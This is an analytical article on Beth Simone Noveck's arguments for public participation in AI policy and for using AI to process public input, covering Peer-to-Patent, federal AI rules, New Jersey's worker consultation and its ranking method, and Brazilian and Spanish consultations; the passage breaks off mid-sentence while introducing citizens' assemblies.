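# Beth Simone Noveck on public participation in AI governance and regulation

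## Who is Beth Simone Noveck, and what does she mean by public participation?

Beth Simone Noveck is an American legal scholar and former government official who studies how public institutions can use what members of the public know. She teaches at Northeastern University and heads two of its centres, the Burnes Center for Social Change and the Governance Lab, or GovLab, which helps governments design ways of consulting the public. In recent years she has written mostly about artificial intelligence. She argues that the public should have a say in how governments regulate and use AI, and that governments can use AI to hear from the public on any subject. Both arguments rest on a view of participation she developed much earlier in a project on software patents.

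Beth Simone Noveck is a lawyer and political theorist by training, according to her official GovLab biography. She was teaching at New York Law School when she started the patent project. In 2009 she joined the Obama White House as a deputy chief technology officer and led its Open Government Initiative, a programme to make federal agencies more transparent and more willing to take outside help. She later advised the British prime minister's office and sat on Chancellor Angela Merkel's Digital Council in Germany. Governor Phil Murphy made her New Jersey's first Chief Innovation Officer in 2018, and in 2024 she became the state's first Chief AI Strategist, a post she has since left.

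Noveck's *Wiki Government* (2009) used the patent project as a model for the rest of government. *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* (2015) examined how officials might find and use expertise outside their agencies, and *Solving Public Problems* (2021) covered how public servants work. *Reboot* (2026) is about AI and democracy.

### Peer-to-Patent

A patent gives its owner a monopoly for about twenty years, and only inventions that are new and not obvious qualify. A patent examiner therefore has to compare each application with the "prior art", which Lampe (2023), in *Crowdsourcing in patent examination*, defines as any evidence that an invention is already known. Prior art can be an earlier patent, a journal article, a conference talk, a product manual or a piece of software.

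In her 2008 essay *Wiki-Government*, which preceded the book of nearly the same name, Noveck described why patent examiners struggled to find earlier evidence of an invention. They had less than 20 hours for each application and a backlog of about 800,000. They searched databases that held patents but missed much of the code, websites and products in which software ideas often first appear. Inventors had no legal duty to search thoroughly themselves. Outsiders could send in publications, but they had to pay a fee and could not include an explanation, and the office received only 40 to 100 such submissions a year.

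Noveck proposed on her blog in 2005 that the office should ask the public. She often gets sole credit for what followed, though snippets (2010), a patent-law newsletter, traces the project to a close collaboration between her, IBM and the US Patent and Trademark Office. The pilot opened in June 2007 and worked like this:

1. An inventor volunteered an application, and the project posted it online for up to four months. In return the patent office examined it ahead of its turn.
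2. Anyone who registered could join the group reviewing that application, discuss it and divide up the search.
3. Members uploaded the prior art they found and explained how it bore on a particular claim, meaning one of the statements in which the inventor sets out what the patent should cover.
4. The group rated the uploads, and the ten best went to the examiner. The discussion did not, which limited the room for lobbying.
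5. The examiner still ran a search of her own and made the decision alone, on legal grounds.

So the public had one question to answer: is there relevant prior art? Noveck attributes the project's success to that wording. An examiner cannot lawfully use the opinion that software patents are a bad idea, however many people hold it. She can use an old manual that describes the same mechanism, because she can check its date, compare it with the claim and cite it in a rejection. The manual's value to her doesn't depend on how many people send it. The question also filters out some unhelpful submissions, since people with only a grievance have nothing to upload. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, her December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Noveck recalled clear, usable contributions and very little spam.

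The early figures were encouraging. In the first year, the public supplied about 173 items on 40 applications, and examiners relied on them to reject nine applications, according to Nextgov's *USPTO encouraged by peer patent review* (2008). Loiselle, Lynch and Sherrerd's *Evaluation of the Peer to Patent Pilot Program* (2009), a student project sponsored by the patent office, examined the first decisions on 125 applications. The public had sent in 438 items, and examiners cited them in rejecting 26 applications, about one in five. Of the examiners who answered a survey, 67 wanted something similar as regular practice and 29 did not. But 92 of 102 said that an ordinary search could have found everything the public sent them. One examiner complained of receiving two IBM manuals, each over 200 pages long, with no indication of where to look.

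A first rejection also doesn't end a patent application. The applicant can narrow the claims, argue back and try again, so a better test is to compare what happened to these applications years later with what happened to similar ones outside the pilot. Kim and Mitra-Kahn (2020), in *The unintended consequences of crowdsourcing prior art search*, found no significant effect on the share of applications that the office allowed. Applicants in the pilot asked more often for examination to continue after a final rejection, and examiners did more searching. Later patents cited the pilot's applications more, which economists usually take as a sign of value. An earlier draft, Mitra-Kahn and Kim's *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, compared 225 pilot applications with 580 others and found a slight fall in allowances and no change in citations. Neither the allowance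 result nor the citation result therefore looks very secure, but the extra work appears in both versions.

Lampe studied 520 applications from the original pilot and a second one, and he too found no effect on the chance of a grant. But patents that had gone through public review cited roughly 40 percent more non-patent material, and their examiners drew on less typical technical fields. Some of the increase in non-patent references may come from applicants, because Lampe could not separate their references from the examiners'. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a separate field experiment on peer review of patent applications. Examiners searched more and granted fewer applications at the first decision, but the effects were weaker and the costs higher than the researchers had expected from earlier writing.

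Together, these studies support the claim that outsiders can give officials relevant material they would otherwise be less likely to use. They provide much weaker evidence that the decisions improved, though the grant rate is a crude measure because a patent approved with narrower claims still counts as a grant.

Noveck told the subcommittee that the project's success in several countries showed that "ordinary people can meaningfully contribute to complex decision processes". The reviewers whom Loiselle and colleagues describe were ordinary in the sense that nobody had appointed them, but they were largely computer professionals and engineers. Of the 52 who answered a question about the patent process, 51 claimed at least some knowledge of it.

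The patent office ended the pilot in 2011. The GovLab's *Peer to Patent* credits it with inspiring similar pilots in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and with helping to loosen the rules on outside submissions in the America Invents Act of 2011. The pilot had also shaped White House policy by then. Law Journal Newsletters (2009) reported that the administration featured it on its website as an example of open government.

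### The public as a source of knowledge

In *Wiki-Government*, Noveck disputed an old argument for rule by professionals, that citizens can voice opinions based on their values but cannot make decisions based on facts. She associated this argument with Max Weber and Walter Lippmann. She thought the public could usefully supply facts, and she wanted more participation "not in setting values but in supplying information". She complained that institutions recognise expertise by job title and so overlook graduate students, retired executives and serious hobbyists. She wanted to keep the professionals and leave the decisions to them, though her view is easy to mistake for hostility to experts.

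She has since broadened her idea of what counts as knowledge. In the 2025 testimony she asks Congress to draw on expertise that is "both credentialed and lived". Lived expertise is what people learn by living under a rule or depending on a service. One of her model questions for a draft bill is which provision affects the respondent's community, and how. This is a reasonable extension, because a person who has struggled with a benefits form knows something about it that its author may not. But it goes beyond what Peer-to-Patent tested. An examiner can check a manual against a patent claim, while a legislator who reads an account of hardship has to judge how common it is and how much weight to give it. In some of the exercises she now recommends, residents also say which problems matter most to them, which is a question about values, and the 2008 essay left those to others.

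Noveck calls participation in lawmaking "crowdlaw". Her *Crowdlaw* (2018) defines it as city councils and parliaments using technology to engage with citizens at every stage of making law and policy. She presents it mainly as a way to get policies that achieve their aims, and only secondarily as a way to make the process more legitimate through more deliberation. Alsina and Martí's *The Birth of the CrowdLaw Movement* (2018), published in the same journal issue, gives quality and legitimacy equal weight. The difference affects how to judge results, because on Noveck's account a consultation that everyone found fair but that did not improve the law has mostly failed.

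A shorter companion piece, Noveck's *Forging Smarter Cities through CrowdLaw* (2018), names three things that set crowdlaw apart from older kinds of participation. It has a formal link to decisions, spending or power; it seeks expertise and ideas as well as opinions; and it covers the whole process by which an institution digests what it receives, of which the website is only a part. She divides lawmaking into five stages and gives an example of each:

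- identifying a problem: vTaiwan, an online consultation process that had dealt with 26 national issues, among them the regulation of Uber
- finding solutions: Better Reykjavik, where the city council's committees considered the five highest-rated ideas each month
- drafting: Brazil's internet bill of rights, the Marco Civil, whose first draft drew more than 800 contributions
- implementation: MindLab, a Danish government unit that designed services together with citizens and businesses
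- evaluation: TransGov, a platform on which Ghanaians report on the progress of local building projects

The stages matter because each needs different information. A resident may know what is wrong with a bus route but have nothing to offer on the wording of a transport bill. Noveck admits that some of the examples fit loosely, since MindLab made little use of new technology and TransGov is not strictly about legislation. She also concedes that only empirical testing can settle whether crowdlaw makes democratic decisions better or worse. In this piece she already names AI, gene editing and self-driving vehicles as subjects that officials are often ill-equipped to handle alone.

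### Why online consultation disappointed her

Noveck thinks thirty years of websites and comment forms have mostly made government less wise, despite how much the public knows. She has two standard examples. The first comes from her time on Barack Obama's presidential transition team, which invited Americans to propose ideas for the new administration's first hundred days. By her account, 125,000 people took part and sent in 44,000 ideas, and the team had no way to find the good ones. (Her testimony dates this to 2007, but Obama won the election in November 2008, so it must have happened the following winter.) The second is the Federal Communications Commission's rulemaking on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, which drew 22 million comments. In West and Noveck's podcast *How technology can help save democracy* (2026), she concludes that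 governments seldom ask the public anything because they cannot listen to the answers.

Volume is one part of her explanation. She cites a British government estimate that 25 analysts need three months to get through 30,000 responses to a consultation. The other part is design, and her example is Decide Madrid, the city's participation website. Residents submitted more than 28,000 proposals in seven years, and the city enacted one. A proposal had to win the support of one percent of the population, and more than a year passed between its submission and its final consideration. Faster reading would not have removed either obstacle, and it would have done little to fix the transition team's question, which was so broad that almost anything counted as an answer.

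AI helps far more with the first of these problems than with the second. Software can now group thousands of comments by theme and remove the duplicates in minutes, so Noveck believes large consultations have become practical. She adds that the usefulness of the answers depends on how the process is designed. If a question is vague, summarizing 22 million replies to it doesn't correct the problem.

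### Two claims about AI

Noveck's writing on AI contains two separate proposals. The first is participation in AI policy, in which members of the public help decide how governments regulate, buy or use AI. New Jersey did this when its AI Task Force sought the views of more than 2,200 workers. The second is AI for participation, in which governments use AI tools to collect, sort and summarise what people say about any policy. Bowling Green, Kentucky, did this when it used a free AI tool to analyse more than 8,000 comments about the city's future growth.

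A government could combine the two proposals by using AI to sort the public's comments on an AI bill, but it's possible to support either one without the other. A city council might welcome software that summarises comments on zoning and still think that specialists should write the rules for advanced AI. Someone who wants citizens to help write those rules might not trust a language model to report what the citizens said. Most of Noveck's examples, and nearly all of her figures, concern the second proposal. A successful consultation on roads or wildfire recovery is evidence that governments can listen to large numbers of people, but it doesn't show how much the public can contribute to AI governance.

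## What has she said about who should make AI policy?

Noveck has set out her views on AI policy mostly in short replies to government announcements, and her requests depended a good deal on what the government had just done. She also tends to argue in the same essay for public participation in AI policy and for using AI as a listening tool.

### The federal rules of 2023 and 2024

On 1 November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies on budgets and management, published draft rules for their use of AI. Each agency would have to appoint a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks. The draft also told agencies to consult the groups an AI system would affect, including underserved communities, and to use what they heard in their decisions. Agencies could choose among these methods:

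- user testing
- requests for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal
- customer feedback
- public hearings or meetings, such as listening sessions
- any other transparent process

Noveck replied two days later in *AI for the People* (2023), an essay on the GovLab's blog, and called these methods antiquated. She granted that they had some value but thought they were limited in scale, speed and accessibility. When many people did respond, neither the agency nor the public could take in what they said.

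She asked OMB to require each chief AI officer to consult the public regularly, and to use AI to make the consultations more effective and fairer. She also objected to a phrase that required agencies to consult only "to the extent practicable". She had existing software in mind. More than 500 governments used Citizen Lab, a consultation platform that groups comments by topic. Your Priorities, a free tool, flagged abusive posts for moderators and let officials ask a chatbot for all the comments on one subject. Facebook's SeamlessM4T could translate writing into 100 languages, so people who spoke little English could take part.

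OMB's draft already provided for participation in AI policy by giving people affected by a system a say in how an agency designed and used it. Noveck accepted that duty, and her proposed additions were mostly about using AI for public participation, apparently on subjects well beyond AI, since she proposed tying the officers' job to "innovating public engagement through AI". An official appointed to oversee an agency's algorithms would have become partly responsible for how the agency listened to the public in general.

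The word "antiquated" is too harsh. The last item on OMB's list would have allowed every tool she recommended. User testing, in which officials watch people try to use a system, can also expose faults that nobody would think to put in a written comment. Her complaint that nothing in the draft required agencies to use newer tools is more convincing, because a busy agency has little reason to try an optional method.

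OMB issued the final rules on 28 March 2024 and explained in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024) how it had dealt with the public's comments. It had asked eight questions and received 208 written submissions in about five weeks, and it changed the rules in response to some of them. Agencies now had to share the code of AI software built specially for them, with some exceptions. A chief AI officer who waived a safeguard had to certify every year that the waiver was still valid and publish a summary of the reasons. OMB also added some uses to its lists of uses presumed to affect people's rights or safety, and removed others.

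Commenters had also asked for stricter qualifications for the chief AI officers. OMB answered that the rules had to suit very different agencies, and that the rules already recommended, and sometimes required, consulting experts inside and outside the agency. Its discussion of the officers' role contains nothing like the regular public consultation Noveck had asked for.

She replied with an essay titled *New White House Guidance on AI: Strong on Skills, Short on Public Engagement*. According to Northeastern University School of Law's summary, she argued that the rules did not realise the full potential of AI in government. Her complaint had hardly changed since November, and it still seems to have been about using AI for public participation at least as much as about the public's role in AI policy.

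OMB's experience doesn't fit her diagnosis very well. A handful of officials can read 208 submissions without software, and the traditional request for comments led to changes that an outsider can trace. Its weakness was that so few people responded, even though the rules covered most of the federal government. Translation might have brought in a few more, but a tool that summarises comments doesn't help reach people who never heard about the request.

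### Federal projects with no public input

By late 2025 Noveck was making a more basic objection, that the Trump administration had not consulted the public at all about the large AI projects it was starting.

In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centres for up to 50 years, according to *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Department of the Air Force, in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, describes the land as underutilised and presents the plan as a response to two of the president's executive orders, one of them on faster permits for data centres. Noveck thought the plan looked like privatisation. In a Bluesky post announcing her essay on the plan, she put the area at 3,000 acres and complained that the Air Force had arranged no community input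 or oversight.

Later that autumn she turned to the Genesis Mission, a project led by the Department of Energy that President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The OECD describes its central product as a single secure platform that joins the department's 17 national laboratories with supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI systems. Within about a week of the launch, Noveck published an essay asking whom this "moonshot" would serve. She objected that it centralised research without democratic oversight, created a closed environment run on corporate lines, and neglected research that communities need. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

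Both essays concern participation in AI policy, broadly defined to include where the government puts data centres and which research it pays for. The public plausibly has something to add on these questions. A person who lives beside an air base can describe the local roads and water supply without knowing how a language model works. The Genesis Mission is a harder case because deciding which research should come first is partly a question about values, and Noveck had not asked the public to settle such questions in 2008. When she announced the two essays, she identified what was missing but did not propose a procedure for supplying it.

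*Accountable Algorithms*, which she wrote with research fellow Dane Gambrell, appeared on 1 December 2025 and covers AI that influences officials' decisions without replacing the officials. Some laws forbid fully automated decisions, but Noveck and Gambrell argue that these bans miss the large "middle space" in which software produces a score or a recommendation and a person acts on it. Noveck listed their remedies as transparency, registers of the algorithms that governments use, routes to redress and trained public servants. These measures would help people discover that an algorithm had affected a decision and then challenge it. None of them gives the public a say in whether an agency adopts an algorithm, although people could at least use a register to see which algorithms they might object to.

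### *Reboot* and democratic AI

Yale University Press published Noveck's *Reboot* on 23 June 2026. Kirkus Reviews calls it a tour of the political hazards of unchecked AI that asks citizens "to take the wheel". The publisher's description instead emphasizes that people have built extraordinary tools but are not using them where they are most needed, to make institutions work better. In an adapted extract on The Living Library, Noveck draws on Brazil's experience to argue that participation becomes meaningful only when it is connected to decisions, and she restates her case for using AI to support participation.

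In an interview about the book, Route Fifty's *Former New Jersey official argues AI could strengthen, not weaken, democratic institutions* (2026), she said that some very powerful and extraordinarily wealthy companies were in charge of AI. She added that the public had little insight into their products and little means of holding them to account. She compared this with social media, where in her view governments gave up the public square to commercial firms and young people suffered addiction and poor mental health as a result. She expected AI to make such problems far worse, because people come to depend on it and a company could use it to sell them things or push a political agenda.

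Noveck calls for "democratic AI", a term she uses in two ways. *About Us*, the introduction to Reboot Democracy, the blog she edits, defines it as tools, policies and practices that help people gather knowledge, weigh choices and carry out public action, in contrast to commercial AI that often serves profit or control. In the Route Fifty interview, she says she insists on the term to draw attention to the need for "much more democratic control over these tools". A city that used a commercial model to summarise residents' comments might meet the blog's definition, but the residents would have no more control over AI than before, because the model's owner could still change it, raise its price or withdraw it without asking anybody in the city.

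In the same interview, Noveck says that AI is a set of tools that does nothing by itself, and that managers, not AI, fire workers. In this view, control depends on who owns the tools, who buys them and what they choose to do with them. A reviewer of the book for the Australian magazine Inside Story instead sees AI as a new kind of technology that can operate outside direct human control. If the reviewer is right, public ownership would solve only part of the problem, because a city can lose control of a system it owns.

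### Buying and building

Noveck wants governments to influence AI companies through what they buy as well as through regulation. She told Route Fifty that governments could use their "procurement or regulatory authority to push back on private companies and make demands". She was particularly interested in American states that pool their purchasing power, at a time when Congress was trying to stop states from regulating AI. She thought the debate over the proposed ban focused too much on whether models were safe and how companies had tested them.

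Her case for procurement as a faster route than legislation is partly implicit. A state that buys software can put conditions into its next contract, such as limits on what the supplier does with residents' data, usually without a new law. It is also harder for a company to refuse several states buying together than one. Noveck comes closest to arguing from speed when she talks about building tools. In the podcast with West, she says there are not "enough hours in the day" to rewrite every bad policy, and that governments can meanwhile make existing policies easier to use.

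But a contract binds only the supplier who signs it, and only for what the government buys. It would not protect anyone from an AI system that a landlord or private employer uses. Governments also acquire AI in ways that leave little room to bargain. *What is Public and Democratic AI and Why it Matters* (2026), part of a workshop series from InnovateUS, the training project Noveck founded, lists some of them: pilots, heavily discounted offers to the public sector, and AI features in software an agency already uses. When a supplier adds a chatbot to an existing product, the agency may never have negotiated over it.

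Noveck also proposes that public bodies run and control smaller AI models of their own to complement commercial services, which she considers necessary too. In April 2026 she moderated sessions in the InnovateUS series on shared AI infrastructure in countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Spain, and on how to govern and pay for public AI.

She uses "AI for public purpose" for tools that governments and their partners build to meet a public need, and gave Route Fifty two examples. GrantWell, which her students built with the state of Massachusetts, helps small towns apply for grants. It is free and open source, so other states can adopt it. Los Angeles worked with the University of California, Los Angeles on an algorithm that predicts who is likely to become homeless, so that officials can call them and offer help before that happens. But a tool built for a public purpose isn't necessarily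 under public control. Residents might have strong views about a government ranking them by their risk of losing their homes, and Noveck does not mention that anyone asked them.

Her clearest example of people shaping a tool involves parents of children with disabilities. American school districts give these parents a plan that sets out the help their child is entitled to, and she says it can run to 100 pages. Her students worked with Innovate Public Schools, a Californian group, and a network of parents, none of them native English speakers, on a free tool that translates and summarises the plan. As West and Noveck discuss, it would be better to shorten the plan. The parents had a valuable influence on the design of one piece of software, but they did not gain a say over the school districts' rules or use of AI.

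In the same podcast, she argues that governments have to keep testing AI tools after they adopt them. A tool's answers may change from one day to the next, sometimes because the company that supplies the underlying model has changed it. A sensible contract would therefore give the agency the right to repeat its tests after purchase. Noveck adds that most governments lack staff who know how to do such tests.

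### How much would the public decide?

Noveck seems to want governments to make AI policy with the public, rather than leave it to experts and companies. She has said directly that the public should take part, both in 2023, when she called for chief AI officers to consult the public regularly, and in 2026, when she told Route Fifty how New Jersey had asked residents and state workers "what should be our AI policy?" and what they did and did not want to do with the tools. She has also explicitly objected to corporate control.

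The claim that she objects to rule by experts is more of an inference, drawn largely from her older writing on patents and lawmaking. In her recent remarks on AI, she criticises companies much more than specialists, and some of her proposals, such as repeated testing, would need more specialists in government.

The summary also makes AI policy sound more central to her work than it is. In the Route Fifty interview, she complained that people who discuss only a narrow set of issues about governing AI are "not talking about using AI to govern". When asked what a government executive should do about AI today, she recommended training all staff and talking with them about how to use the tools in daily work. Her example was New Jersey's public defender, who, before choosing any technology with her team, asked them what problem they were trying to solve. She didn't include consulting the public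 about AI in that advice, although she had praised it earlier in the interview.

Since 2023, Noveck has become more cautious about using AI to process public comments. In *AI for the People* she presented software that sorts and summarises comments as a remedy for slow and unequal consultation, and did not discuss what a summary might leave out. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy in August 2026, she warns that automated summaries are not neutral, because each one determines which views officials see. She sets five standards for them: a summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the original comments, be open to challenge by the people it represents, and have a clear connection to consequential decisions.

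Noveck has held the last of these standards since Peer-to-Patent, and she repeated it to Congress in December 2025, when she complained that too many consultations produce nothing decision-makers can use. The standard leaves open how much power the public should have. A "connection" could mean that a regulator must read the public's answers, publish a reply to them, or do what they recommend. In the patent project the examiner kept the whole decision, which was reasonable when the public was supplying documents. An expert can't check residents' objections to police use of facial recognition in the same way, and Noveck does not say whether a city may go ahead despite them. Nor does she say whether the public's answers should bind AI companies. Contract conditions would bind a supplier, but officials write the contract, so the public would influence the company only as far as those officials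 chose to listen.

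## How would structured public input work, and what has it achieved?

Noveck gave her most practical account of structured public input on 17 December 2025, when she told a House subcommittee how Congress could use AI to consult the public. Her proposal would work the same way for a bill on farming as for one on AI. Her main example of participation in AI policy is New Jersey, where she co-chaired a task force that asked workers about AI.

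### The procedure

Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, and its committees have about 40 percent fewer staff than in 1980. Noveck therefore proposed three small trials that would add little work. A committee could ask the public to suggest questions for witnesses at a hearing, or to comment on a draft bill. It could also ask which problems in a field such as rural health care are most urgent, before anyone drafts a law. The trials follow roughly the same steps:

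1. The committee explains the subject and asks something specific. A person who suggests a question for a witness also explains why it matters and supplies any evidence. A person who comments on a bill says where the wording is unclear, what effects to expect and what wording would be better.
2. The online form stays open for a short, fixed period.
3. AI software removes duplicates and off-topic messages, groups the rest by theme or by clause, and drafts a summary with links to the original submissions.
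4. Staff check the summary and pass it to the members.
5. The committee publishes a short account of which suggestions it used, which it did not, and why.

Noveck asks for the full fifth step only when the public comments on a bill. For priority-setting, she suggests a one-page memo on the main themes. Her plan for hearings has no such step, so people whose questions went unused might never learn why.

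Committees would keep full discretion over whether to use any of the input they received, which makes a trial easy for politicians to accept. But the examiners in Peer-to-Patent had to decide on legal grounds, while a committee can reject a suggestion for any reason.

### New Jersey asks workers about AI

Governor Murphy created New Jersey's AI Task Force in October 2023. In the summer of 2024, its working group on jobs consulted private-sector workers about generative AI, which produces text and images. The consultation ran for about three weeks in English and Spanish, and about 2,200 people took part. The Governor's Office promised in *Murphy Administration Seeks NJ Worker Input on Generative AI* (2024) that the results would inform the Task Force's recommendations.

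Participants were asked what the biggest effect of generative AI on the state's workforce would be over the next five years. They saw two possible effects at a time and picked the bigger one, as often as they liked. According to the NJ AI Task Force, 59 of the 96 statements described problems and 37 described opportunities. The working group drafted the statements with Policy Synth, an AI toolkit that ran thousands of web searches, and the Task Force told participants that human experts had edited the wording.

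So the workers were making a forecast, and a worker could expect job losses to be the biggest effect and still want no new law. Noveck, however, later described New Jersey as having asked people what its AI policy should be.

### How pairs become a ranking

New Jersey used All Our Ideas, a free website for pairwise ranking that began at Princeton. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) explains the method behind the original site. A choice between two ideas shows only which one a person prefers. A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate how much each person values each idea, then converts the difference between two ideas' estimated values into the chance that that person would pick one over the other. An idea's score, from 0 to 100, is the average of those chances across all participants and all rival ideas.

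Here is an invented example. A town asks what it should pay for first: street lights, buses or benches. Only Maya and Tom take part, and the model estimates these chances that each idea would win:

| Idea | Maya's choices | Tom's choices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street lights | 16% against buses, 84% against benches | 84% against buses, 84% against benches | 67 |
| Buses | 84% against lights, 98% against benches | 16% against lights, 50% against benches | 62 |
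| Benches | 16% against lights, 2% against buses | 16% against lights, 50% against buses | 21 |

Street lights score (16 + 84 + 84 + 84) ÷ 4 = 67. This means they have a 67 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen rival when a randomly chosen participant decides. It does not mean that 67 percent of people voted for them.

In symbols, the score of idea i is 100 × the average of Φ(θji − θjk) over every participant j and every other idea k. Here θji is how much participant j values idea i, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a gap of 0 into 50 percent and a gap of 1 into 84 percent. In the example, Maya values buses at 1, lights at 0 and benches at −1, and Tom values lights at 1 and the other two at 0.

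In practice, participants see only a few of the possible pairs. New Jersey's 96 statements make 4,560 pairs, and the workers cast nearly 68,000 votes, or about 31 each. Salganik and Levy's model uses other people's votes to estimate how a person would have voted on the pairs they didn't see, so its estimate for someone who voted twice is based mostly on everyone else's votes.

The method has clear advantages over a comment form. Participants cannot call everything urgent, and a campaign cannot easily push one idea up the list because the software chooses the pairs. Its weakness is that the list can leave out ideas that matter to participants. Salganik and Levy let participants add ideas, and when New York City used the site to plan for a greener city, 1,436 people added 464 ideas to the original 25. New Jersey's instructions mention only voting, not adding ideas. An earlier experiment cited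 by Salganik and Levy suggests why this matters. Researchers asked people what they valued in a job, and nearly everyone who saw five answers picked one of them, but almost 60 percent of those who saw no answers named something outside the five.

### What the workers' ranking changed

The workers ranked these five effects highest:

1. Privacy law will struggle to keep up with AI surveillance.
2. Workers will feel less secure because AI could replace them at any time.
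3. More older workers will be unemployed or underemployed.
4. Workers who lose their jobs to AI will struggle financially.
5. AI will take over entry-level tasks, leaving fewer openings for people with little education or experience.

Almost all of the top 50 statements were negative. This is only partly because most of the 96 statements on the full list described problems, since a random 50 would have included about 31 of them.

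The working group then took the workers' biggest concerns back to Policy Synth. As Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025) describes, the software produced 1,101 proposals in response to those concerns and another 1,451 from its own web research. (Citizens Foundation hosts All Our Ideas and helped build Policy Synth, so it has an interest in the method's success.) Experts cut the proposals to a shortlist of 40, covering eight problem areas, and the Task Force ended up with four recommendations on work:

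- teach AI skills in schools, colleges and job training
- expand the state's careers website so that it tracks changes in the labour market
- pay for retraining and support people who are changing jobs, with special training for older workers
- help small businesses adopt generative AI

The support for job changers closely matches the workers' concerns about age and displacement, and the training might help people who can no longer find entry-level work. Helping small businesses adopt AI addresses none of the top five concerns. None of the four recommendations deals with surveillance, which the workers ranked first.

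Surveillance was one of the eight problem areas on the shortlist, so it must have dropped out late, but the Task Force did not explain why. Its appendix refers to five recommendations on work, though there are only four, and the introduction to those four mentions bias audits, which none of them includes. The group may have cut one shortly before it finished. Another chapter calls for strong privacy protection, but mainly in the state's own use of AI, which would do little for a warehouse worker whose employer tracks her with cameras.

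Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024) credits the process with two outcomes: free AI training for public servants and a system for monitoring the labour market. The training is weak evidence of the process's influence because the state launched it in July 2024, before most or all of the workers had voted. The NJ AI Task Force's *NJ State Worker Survey* (2024) also links the training to a separate survey, which more than 5,000 state employees had answered in May and June. The monitoring system is stronger evidence because the recommendation came after the vote, although the system builds on an existing state website. According to Government Technology, the Task Force ended with its report, while the state's other AI work continued.

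The consultation probably influenced which problems the working group studied, but neither outcome credited to it is a rule about how employers may use AI.

Noveck's testimony gives one other example from AI policy. In 2018 the German government, with help from the GovLab and a Harvard research centre, invited outside comments on its plans for a national AI strategy. She uses the case to show how experts and civil society groups can attach suggestions to specific clauses, which makes the suggestions easier for staff to review. She does not say what the government changed as a result.

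### Brazil's Senate and Decide Madrid

Noveck cites much larger figures for consultations on other subjects. Since 2015, Brazil's Senate has let people submit questions for committee hearings online or by a free telephone line. Staff pass the most relevant ones to the committee's chair, who decides which to use. In 2024, the public sent in 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, an average of 157 per hearing.

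Noveck told the subcommittee that senators had responded to roughly 90 percent of the public's questions. Her source for the Brazilian case, *From Citizen to Senator* (Noveck, Dias De Queiroz and colleagues, 2025), makes the weaker claim that senators "read or responded to" 90 percent. The difference is large in practice, because senators could hardly answer 140 questions aloud at one hearing. The figure measures how much of the public's input received some attention, not how often a question changed a bill.

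Madrid enacted one of the more than 28,000 proposals submitted through Decide Madrid, according to Noveck. She blames the high threshold of support and the long wait, which are probably part of the reason. But adopting a proposal is also much harder than having a senator read out a question, which takes a minute, because the city has to find money and staff for it. Even with a well-designed website, a city would enact only a small share of what people proposed.

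A fairer comparison is with another Brazilian Senate channel, through which anyone can propose a law in 140 characters. Noveck and colleagues count more than 120,000 proposals, which influenced 46 bills, but no proposal became law as submitted. A proposal goes to a committee automatically if it gains 20,000 supporters within four months. A senator can also take up an idea with few supporters, as Paulo Paim did with a plan for hanging vegetable gardens in centres that teach people with disabilities. This second option, which Madrid's website seems to have lacked, fits Noveck's view that an idea's value does not depend on how many people support it.

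The Brazilian and Spanish figures show that a legislature can routinely handle large numbers of contributions and that a badly designed process can waste them, though neither set of figures concerns rules for AI.

### Officials may ignore the answers

A committee with full discretion can collect the public's suggestions and do nothing with them. Aaronson and Moreno found something close to this in *Lost in Translation* (2025), their study of how three governments consulted the public on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73.

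Colombia's science ministry released a draft plan two days before the consultation opened, accepted comments for just over a week and published the final version six days after comments closed. Officials told the researchers they had worked useful comments into the text, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry did not mark any changes. The American agency had asked for comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download. Its officials acknowledged the comments but did not show how those comments had affected its report.

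Australia did much more. Officials held roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people, then published a response that matched public concerns to planned measures. One measure was a temporary expert group, which they set up after submissions called for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still rated none of the three governments as "responsive", because none had really changed its policies. This seems harsh on Australia, though an advisory group is a much smaller concession than a new rule.

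The American case also complicates Noveck's advice to ask specific questions. The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Some seemed confused by the number and detail of the questions. A useful question therefore has to be one that the intended respondents can answer and that officials need answered.

Noveck agrees that the larger risk is that engagement "goes nowhere". She proposes designing each exercise around a decision that officials have to make, then publishing what they heard and what they did with it. Officials are more likely to read answers they need, and a published account makes it easier to see what they left out, though it does not oblige them to act. New Jersey published its workers' ranking but gave no reason for leaving out surveillance, so it did not follow the fifth step of her procedure.

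Noveck also wants Congress to set up a small permanent team, like those in the Brazilian and Chilean legislatures, to run consultations. New Jersey's innovation office, which had similar duties, became a permanent agency by law in January 2026, according to Vital City. A permanent team could at least be expected to explain what happened to last year's answers.

### Volunteers do not represent the public

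People choose whether to answer an open consultation, so those who respond may differ from those who don't. The NJ AI Task Force acknowledged that its consultation was "not a representative survey". It also published a survey of 1,307 adults whom Rutgers University selected to represent the state. About 64 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 14 percent expected the opposite. This suggests that the workers' general pessimism was widely shared, but it does not show whether a representative group would also have put surveillance first.

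State employees gave a very different impression. In their survey, also voluntary, 67 percent expected generative AI to bring more positive than negative changes for workers, and only 25 percent feared losing jobs to it. The two groups had different employers and answered different questions, so the results do not contradict each other. But a government that had consulted only one group would have gotten a misleading picture.

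Citizens' assemblies address this problem directly. An assembly's members are chosen by lot to reflect the population, and they study an issue together before making recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants assemblies to help decide what AI should be for and what it should never do. She would prefer to start with them, but she thinks there may not be enough time. Her plan therefore has three stages:

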